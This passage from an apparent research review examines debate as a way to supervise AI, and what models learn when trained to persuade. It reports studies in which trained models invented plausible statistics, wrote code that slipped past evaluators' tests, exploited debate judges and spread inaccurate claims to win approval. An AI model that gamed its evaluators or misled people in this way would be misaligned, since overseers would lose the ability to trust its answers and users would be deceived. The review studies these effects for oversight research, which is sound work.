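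The judges were right only about 51% of the time, with or without manipulation. In the toy model's terms, using a manipulation added 0.37 to a debater's log-odds of winning, while being right added about 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Training on these debates would therefore have rewarded manipulation more than truth. But it would hardly have rewarded truth even without manipulation, so the experiment can't show how much manipulation harms debates that would otherwise reward truth.

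Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the gap to speaking order, but they never swapped the order within a story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories differed greatly in difficulty. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 29% for a story about a missing briefcase to 72% for one about a missing quarterback. The apparent advantage of speaking first may be a difference between stories. The main comparison doesn't have this problem, because both sides of every story received every manipulation. But four stories are a small sample, and the main test treats verdicts on the same debate as independent.

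People whose written explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In the necklace story the figures were 85% and 25%, because many of the others focused on the colonel's pockets and overlooked the heel marks. But in the quarterback story, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. They also sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, so relying on physical evidence didn't protect them from manipulation. Thinking about the content helps judges only if the debate leads them to the right part of it.

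### Whether debate helps people at all

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two trials that also found that debate did not help people answer more accurately. The questions were hard ones about long texts, and the result was the same whether each side had one turn or two.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and that their confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. The debaters were people, including about half of New York University's debate team. They had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judges could not see, and they could show the judges quotations that were guaranteed to be genuine. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured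 relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted.

Khan and colleagues found a similar advantage for debates between language models in 2024. In both experiments the judges lacked the text that contained the answer, so a debater could help just by showing them part of it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that judges in debate experiments often lack such information. The judges in the Brown experiment couldn't see the story either, but they had no verified quotations, and without them a judge can't easily tell a faithful account from a slanted one. Michael and colleagues caution that their judges had no strong opinions beforehand, so the trial didn't test whether debate can overcome confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

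Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges who already had opinions on the topic. They selected 34 people who broadly accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it, from a pool of 650. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer, questioned either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again. The models could cite scientific sources, and the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

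| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Both groups improved by about seven points after debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was significant overall and among those who accepted the consensus, but not among the sceptics (p = 0.2), who also did better after consultancy. Consultants did the most harm when they argued against a judge who was already right, and half of these judges abandoned the correct answer.

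The same results show that debate would reward honesty more than consultancy would. Consultants convinced the judge in 84% of sessions when they were right and 63% when they were wrong, so lying would lower a consultant's success rate by only 21 percentage points. In debate, the true side won 70% of the time and the false side 30%, a difference of 40 points. On the logarithmic measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed, the reward for honesty is about 0.29 in consultancy and 0.85 in debate. All 896 sessions came from the same 68 people, so the evidence is weaker than the number of sessions suggests.

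Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided this problem by showing each person only one debate. Their experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges in each group began with a false belief about the general subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

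Part of the improvement may come from the debate group's low starting point. A group that scores below 50% on a question with two options has probably been unlucky as well as misinformed, and some of its members would do better on a second attempt anyway. A separate group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. Their accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues got a better result by combining several people's verdicts, with each vote weighted by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before a final verdict did not improve accuracy further.

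Weighting by confidence works only if confident judges are more often right. In these debates, accuracy was 61% among all judges and 75% among the most confident. But in the Brown experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested simpler forms of supervision than debate and found that people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A developer would therefore need to check whether confident judges are more often right on each new kind of question.

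All of these trials used free-form debate, in which debaters argue in ordinary prose, unlike in prover-estimator debate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this format can help with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

### From fixed debates to training

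The debaters' abilities stayed the same during each of these trials, so the results can be used to estimate how much a debater would gain from a manipulation, or from being right, at the start of training. An advantage of 8.6 points is large enough for training to reinforce manipulative speeches if the debater produced them. But Liu and colleagues told their models which manipulations to use, and they acknowledge that they did not study whether training would produce them.

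The effect of that advantage also depends on how often the judge already sides with the truth. Suppose a false debater in Rahman and colleagues' trial could gain the 0.37 in log-odds that manipulation added in the Brown experiment. The true side's chance of winning would fall from 70% to 62%, so it would still win more often than the false side. In the Brown debates, where the true side starts at 51%, its chance would fall to about 42%. This is only an illustration, because the people and topics were different, but it shows why a manipulation's effect on verdicts is hard to interpret without knowing the judge's accuracy.

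Training could also make debaters better at defending false answers. Researchers at New York University ran two pilots in which people who couldn't program judged debates about the output of computer code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explains that they dropped the project mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions. When untrained debaters lie badly, a trial can make debate look safer than it would be after training. Carro and colleagues note that debaters in their own trial defended statements the researchers had written, so the results describe typical false claims, not the most misleading ones a debater could find.

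Training would also change the opponent. If both debaters learned the same manipulation, its effects might cancel out or distract the judge, as in the toy model. None of the 68 Brown debates had a manipulation on both sides, so they can't show which would happen. They also can't show whether an opponent would learn to expose the manipulation, which is what Michael expects debate to rely on.

Finally, the judge during training would probably be a language model. On the Brown debates, the verdicts of the six language models and the human judges shifted in the same direction but by very different amounts. A trial with people may therefore underestimate how strongly a model judge would reward the same manipulation.

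## What models learn when trained to persuade without an opponent

When a debater makes something up, its opponent has a reason to point it out. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, has no such opponent. People rate a model's answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and the predicted ratings serve as the reward. A wrong answer that looks right gets as much reward as a right one. RLHF is therefore close to open consultancy.

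### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers harder to spot. The researchers trained one small model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Both tasks have known solutions, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

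For the passages, Wen and colleagues ran the training twice with different reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers, and the general one on votes from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated people in a pilot study, who usually checked programs with two or three simple tests.

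Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, with the passage in front of them, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
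| Mistaken verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people approved more of the model's answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6 points, but mistaken verdicts rose by 15.6 points. If the number of correct answers stayed the same, then for every 100 answers, people approved about 11 more wrong ones and about 5 fewer correct ones. So training in that run did not make every answer more convincing.

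Both the original and the trained model invented evidence about the passages, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model produced plausible statistics. In one answer about academic publishing, it made up figures for the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also contradicted itself less often, and its reasoning errors were subtler. The trained programming model wrote more tangled, less readable code, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one example, its program passed every test the student thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the student's first test.

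Few of these tactics are peripheral cues, since a careful judge should look for evidence and consistent reasoning. The evaluators also did not become careless. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes because their tests missed the errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model's answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

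However, the experiment may not be typical of RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. According to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen maintains that the set-up was realistic, though the reader disagrees. In a forum version of their critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll write that they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

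A model that can't find the right answer, either because the task is too hard or because of a bug, can raise its reward only by seeming right. The figures in the table are better evidence of what can happen in that situation than of how often ordinary training leads to it.

### Selecting replies that change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, on political opinions. In these, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a language model for about nine minutes, and rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. A language model with web access then checked 466,769 of the claims the models had made. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

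The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. First, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect (best-of-N selection).

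On two Llama models, selecting replies for persuasiveness increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Fine-tuning the models to imitate good persuaders had no significant effect on persuasion (0.26 points) but increased the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points. Selection had a smaller effect on persuasion in the leading commercial models, about 0.63 points on average, possibly because their replies varied less.

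The number of factual claims mattered more than any other feature the researchers examined. They gave the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Presenting facts and evidence was the most effective, shifting opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when given this strategy, and fewer than 10 when given the others. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

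The falsehoods themselves may not have helped. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This test was weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They therefore lean towards seeing inaccuracy as a by-product of making more claims.

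Even as a by-product, inaccurate claims can still mislead people. In the most persuasive combinations of model, strategy and training, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. By these figures, a person talking to the most persuasive AI read about three times as many accurate claims as average (15.5 instead of 4.7) and seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9). A reward for persuasion doesn't discourage inaccurate claims unless someone notices them.

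In October 2026, a smaller experiment found nearly the opposite pattern for the two kinds of training. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts about ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny. They trained a small Llama model in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, mainly so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive texts.
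2. They fine-tuned it on a collection of persuasive arguments.
3. They used *preference optimisation*, which trains a model to favour the better of two texts. The better text was the argument that had changed people's opinions more.

The average change in opinion was 0.103 after the first stage, 0.178 after the second and 0.185 after the third, compared with 0.056 for a neutral text. Imitating persuasive arguments increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations, while preference optimisation made no detectable difference.

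The third stage used pairs of arguments from the same collection as the second, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model, by contrast, was trained on tens of thousands of new conversations. The gain in the second stage is also hard to interpret, because it may partly reflect the model learning to write arguments at all after training on conspiracy pages. GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, even with a persuasive prompt and details about each reader, which is difficult to reconcile with the large effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found for similar models. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. They measured changes in opinion, so their results don't show whether the more persuasive texts were less accurate.

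### Competing for customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to compete for a simulated audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles, and were instructed to remain truthful. For each subject, the audience chose between two messages written by the same model, and training made the model more likely to write messages like the one the majority chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

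Neither message could respond to the other, so a message could win with an invented detail that no one challenged. The table shows the results for the second version. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat the original in 55% of comparisons. The last column gives the share of messages in which GPT-4o found misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task | Model | Gain over the original | Messages with false content |
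|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is for Qwen's social media posts. Even after training, fewer than 1 in 20 of those posts contained disinformation. Their abstract also combines some gains and harms from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, which came from Llama, with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, which came from Qwen.

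Persuasiveness and inaccuracy did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches won hardly any more often after training but misrepresented products more, while Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Some of the errors are also unlikely to have attracted anyone. In two cases, a trained model added a detail that the original model had left out, and got it wrong. One post said a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. One sales pitch called a watch case silicone, though the product description did not say so.

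Hackenburg and colleagues described a similar by-product, in which a model that makes more factual claims also makes more false ones. Comparing these models with others trained on randomly chosen messages could separate the effect of the audience's choices from that of fine-tuning itself.

El and Zou also checked whether the gains depended on the simulated audience. When people compared pairs of product descriptions by Llama, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The checks for false content relied on GPT-4o, although human evaluators validated its accuracy.

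### Why many claims persuade

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies and found that language models were about as persuasive as people. More recent models have overtaken even skilled human persuaders, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for weeks.

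The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The limits also reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how much they changed opinions, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods, with a correlation of just 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied. These are correlations, and the first two use only 13 group averages, so they don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. But the number of claims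 predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which suggests that length alone doesn't explain it. A confident tone doesn't explain it either, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders.

This finding is hard to classify as an effect of either better arguments or peripheral cues. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three explanations. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The number of claims is a cue only in the third explanation, since people respond to content in the first two.

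All three could be true of different people. Careless readers may respond to the number of claims and careful readers to their strength, as in Petty and Cacioppo's experiment with three or nine arguments. But an invented statistic that is precise and relevant looks like a strong argument until someone checks it, so a model that supplies many of them could persuade both kinds of reader.

Neither study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured elaboration, so this remains an inference, but the 2026 results offer some indirect support. Restricting the AI's replies lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, while their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them fell by only 6 to 7 points. People seem to have found the longer replies better argued as well as more pleasant.

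On Petty and Cacioppo's theory, the AI's effect should also have faded faster than the human persuaders' if it had relied more on cues. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect, so there is no sign that its persuasion was more superficial, but both remaining effects are too small to compare precisely.

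A large number of claims would also be a problem in a debate, because refuting a claim usually takes longer than making it. Suppose both debaters have the same word limit, 30% of the liar's claims are false, and each refutation takes three times as many words as the claim. The honest debater would need 90% of its speech to refute them all, leaving only 10% for its own case. It would do better to refute only the false claims that the liar's conclusion depends on, but the judge would then have to recognise that the others don't matter.

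### A logical style and the truth

Models rely on logic and evidence even when nobody asks them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which people asked five models for information or advice on topics such as politics, marketing and mental health. Another language model checked the replies for 40 persuasion techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of 7,657. The most common technique, an appeal to logic, appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies, compared with 22.6% of popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit. People relied more on personal stories and negative emotions.

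The list of persuasion techniques includes encouragement, which appeared in about half of the replies about mental health, so the near-universal use of persuasion is less alarming. Two people who labelled a sample of the models' replies agreed only moderately on the rarer techniques. The difference in style between models and people is more informative, though longer replies have more room for any technique. The audit doesn't show whether training on human ratings produced this style, because it didn't compare the models before and after training.

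Poungpeth and colleagues classified each reply by its form, not its truth, so an invented statistic would count as evidence just as a real one would. The 2025 experiments on political persuasion are the best test of whether this style goes with accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4o to emphasise facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. But replies full of claims can also be accurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less so. A judge therefore can't tell from the style alone whether the claims are true.

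Checking each claim would not be enough either, because a model can mislead people by leaving things out. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader knows all the effects of three policy proposals and the listener knows only some. If the listener knew everything, it would choose one proposal, but the persuader wants it to choose another. The persuader can succeed without stating anything false, by revealing some facts and withholding others.

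OpenAI's model o3 did well at persuading a computer program that responded only to relevant facts when o3 could see what the program knew and valued. When o3 had to find this out by asking questions, it did no better than chance. With people as listeners, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, and the difference was significant when it could see what the listener knew and valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric can make up for a poor understanding of the listener. In a debate, if an opponent were arguing for the proposal the listener would choose with full information, that opponent would have a reason to reveal the missing facts.

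## Experiments that select the most persuasive debaters without training

Hackenburg and colleagues used best-of-N selection to make models more persuasive in political conversations. Other researchers have used it on debaters, who face an opponent. The method takes much less compute than training, and it lets researchers measure whether judges become more or less accurate as debaters get better at winning.

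### Ratings and selection

To compare many debaters at once, researchers convert win rates into *Elo ratings*, which chess players also use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the formula predicts that the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64% of the time, and one rated 200 points above wins 76%. When researchers know the correct answers, they can also give each debater two separate ratings, one for debates in which it defends the correct answer and one for debates in which it defends a false one. The difference between these ratings measures how much a debater gains from arguing for the truth. Researchers usually measure judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same debater, so that neither side is more skilled.

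Best-of-N selection provides debaters of different strengths. Khan and colleagues had a language model read each candidate speech next to a dummy reply, "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong." They kept the speech that led the model to give the debater's answer the highest probability. In one example, two candidates scored about 99.98% and 95%, both high because the dummy reply makes no real argument. This method therefore selects speeches that persuade when unopposed, as in consultancy, even though the debater then uses them in a debate.

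NYU's Alignment Research Group corrected for this in 2024 by generating opposing speeches and choosing the candidate speech that did best against them. This method should favour speeches that anticipate objections.

### Debates about a hidden story

The main positive result comes from Khan and colleagues' experiments with science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. The researchers chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but fewer than half had answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story. In each of three rounds, the two debaters wrote their speeches at the same time. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer when the debaters and consultants used best-of-16 selection.

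| What the judge had | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

GPT-4 Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole story, so debate closed much, but not all, of the gap. People were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. Their confidence did indicate how likely they were to be right. In debates without questions, they were at least 75% confident in about 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

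Khan and colleagues then held a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection or revision. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. On questions the researchers had not used to calculate the ratings, three different judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

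This is evidence that a reward for winning can favour the truth, but selection may not explain the whole trend. The underlying model affected the ratings more than anything else. With best-of-16 selection, GPT-4 Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had −60. A more capable model may simply be better at finding the right passage in a story. But the trend persisted when the researchers plotted only the best-of-N versions of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, so selection probably contributed too.

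Another experiment used a different model, GPT-4 Base, to select the speeches. The GPT-4 Turbo judge was then less accurate than when GPT-4 Turbo had selected them. If selection had mainly exploited the judge's quirks, using another model should have made the judge more accurate. But GPT-4 Base was strongly biased towards one answer position, so it may just have been bad at choosing speeches.

People were also less accurate when they judged weaker debaters. However, two of the weaker debaters produced very similar results with people, even though their ratings from language-model judges differed by 139 points. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. A debater that gets better at persuading a model judge may therefore improve less at persuading people.

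### What quotations and word limits remove

The rules of these debates removed some peripheral cues. In an early test, debaters that wrote 200 or 300 words had higher ratings than those that wrote 100. Khan and colleagues then asked for speeches of about 100 words and rejected any outside 70 to 150. Consultants could write twice as much, so that the judge read a similar amount in both protocols. The language-model judges read each debate twice, with the order of the answers swapped.

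The rule about quotations mattered more. Debaters marked their quotations, and a simple program searched the story for them, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labelled each quotation verified or unverified, and judges were instructed to trust only verified ones. Judges could then rely on the wording of the evidence without trusting the debater, like the politician in Heckett and Conitzer's minimum-wage example.

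When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations from the debates and left only arguments, the GPT-4 Turbo judge became less accurate because debaters could lie more easily. The judge was more accurate with only quotations than with both, so on balance the debaters' arguments helped the false side. They kept the arguments because these made the debates more natural to read and closer to how people use language models.

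Kenton and colleagues (2024) see this as a drawback of the story experiments, because checking quotations may have contributed more to the judge's accuracy than the arguments did, and people supervising advanced AI may not have such a tool. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different version of the story and the judge could not find out.

Verification also doesn't stop a debater from quoting selectively. Khan and colleagues read every case where a human judge chose the wrong answer, which happened in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the misjudged debates, they thought the honest debater had used its evidence badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. In 25%, the judge had misread something or missed key evidence. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge couldn't get the consultant to reveal the key evidence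 it was hiding.

These findings suggest that better arguments for the truth, which training is supposed to produce, would have prevented many of the errors. But the researchers' list of causes had no category for being swayed by a speaker's style, so if a person erred by trusting the more confident debater, the researchers would probably have listed the error under another cause, such as inattention.

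### Why consultancy showed the opposite trend

Selecting more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because consultants became more persuasive by a larger margin when arguing for wrong answers than for correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already taught the models to argue well for correct answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones.

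Some of this decline follows from how researchers measure accuracy in consultancy. The consultant defends the correct answer half the time. If it wins 85% of the time when defending the correct answer and 65% when defending the wrong one, the judge is correct 85% and 35% of the time, which averages to 60%. If selection raises those win rates to 95% and 85%, accuracy falls to 55%. If the consultant always wins, accuracy is 50%.

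The decline also depended on the judge. It occurred with GPT-4 Turbo, which Julian Michael called "way too exploitable" in *Empirical Progress on Debate* because it sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. After NYU's Alignment Research Group fine-tuned the same model on human verdicts, it no longer favoured the consultant's answer. With this judge, more skilled consultants either made no difference to accuracy or slightly improved it. Selecting for persuasion without an opponent therefore need not make a judge less accurate.

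The group also tested whether debate works because the debaters compete. In *double consultancy*, the judge compares two speeches for opposite answers, but the models that wrote them have learned to persuade a judge who reads only one speech. The judge was about as accurate as in a one-round debate, and accuracy rose similarly with the speakers' skill. So the benefit of a one-round debate seems to come from hearing both sides. This is expected, since debaters who speak simultaneously in a single round can't reply to each other. But in Khan and colleagues' experiments, further rounds didn't make language-model judges more accurate, and weaker judges became less accurate after the second round. The story debates therefore support showing a judge verified evidence from both sides more than they support rebuttal.

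### When the judge can see the whole question

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results apply to other subjects. Three of their nine sets of questions had a text that only the debaters could read. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and the judge had the same information as the debaters. The main debater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

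Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Compared with answering alone, which is a more demanding baseline, debate helped all but the weakest judge when there was a hidden text. On the text questions where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 improved a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not improve significantly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 did worse on nine of ten benchmarks when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered without a debate.

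The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker. All five debaters that Kenton and colleagues rated were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer. On tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On tasks without one, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less between debaters. A judge who can work out the answer has less reason to rely on the debate, so a persuasive debater has less influence, whether helpful or harmful.

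Choosing the most persuasive of four speeches raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating but did not significantly improve judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a "mildly negative sign" for debate training. The evidence is very weak, because there were only four speeches to choose from and the debater's own model made the choice, not the judge. The test therefore did little to select speeches that exploit the judge's particular weaknesses.

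Their analysis of 24 mistaken verdicts is more worrying. Twelve concerned logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not take this into account. Telling judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference to their accuracy or lowered it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges given this instruction relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

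In other experiments, the model chose which answer to defend, as it might in training. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones. A reward from open debate would therefore distinguish better between right and wrong answers than one from open consultancy, even where the judge's overall accuracy was no higher.

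### Selecting proposals, critiques and rebuttals

These studies measured how selection affects the judge. Arcadia Alignment measured how it affects proposer accuracy. For each question, its 2026 experiment went through four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This came to about 52,500 texts and cost about $500 per question.
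2. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether each solution was correct, with or without the critique and rebuttal. It answered with a single word, and the researchers used its probability of saying "yes" instead of "no" as the score.
3. For each solution, they calculated the average score it would get if the critic drew m critiques at random and used the most damaging one.
4. They then selected the solution with the highest of these scores out of n random draws, and calculated how often it was correct.

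The last two steps require no further sampling. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, best-of-n selection chooses it with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ. With a pool of 50 and n = 10, the selected solution has an 89% chance of being among the ten that the judge ranks highest.

The method separates the effect of having a critic from the effect of making that critic more persuasive. Suppose the judge scores a correct program and a wrong one as follows, using invented numbers.

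| Program | Score without a critic | Scores after three critiques | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The wrong program wins without a critic, but the correct program has the higher average score when the critic is chosen at random. Selecting the most damaging critique widens the gap but doesn't change the winner, so proposer accuracy stays the same. Selection can also make the wrong program win. If one critique of the correct program were a bluff that lowered its score to 0.05, the correct program would still have the higher average (0.42), but its lowest score would be below the wrong program's.

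Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three sources. Ten were competition programming problems, and the others were visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and theorems to prove in the formal language Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts.

On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that most persuaded a judge without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. This judge hacking appeared with as few as ten samples. On the visual puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so such a judge can still be useful on some tasks.

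Adding a critic reversed the damage on the programming problems. The proposer won less often but was correct more often, and adding a rebuttal improved its accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on the visual puzzles.

The formal proofs were an exception. A critic helped there too, but rebuttals made the proposer win more often and lowered its accuracy, which suggests that some rebuttals persuaded the judge to dismiss valid criticisms. Giving the proposer more room to think, up to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal, worked better than debate on the proofs but worse on programming and visual puzzles.

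Making the critic more persuasive had no clear benefit in any of the three domains. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over many critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the strongest critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. If this holds under stronger selection, developers could get much of the benefit of debate from a critic they haven't rewarded for winning, and would have less reason to worry that it had learned to bluff.

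But the experiment can't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic, because the estimates become noisier as the selection concentrates on fewer critiques. A stronger critic might also help only on harder questions, or only once the proposer has learned to fool an ordinary critic.

### Winning critiques with wrong numbers

Critic selection helped on five of the ten programming problems. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to stronger critics being better at calculating counterexamples, which would mean that selection improved the quality of the arguments. One of its published examples supports this less clearly.

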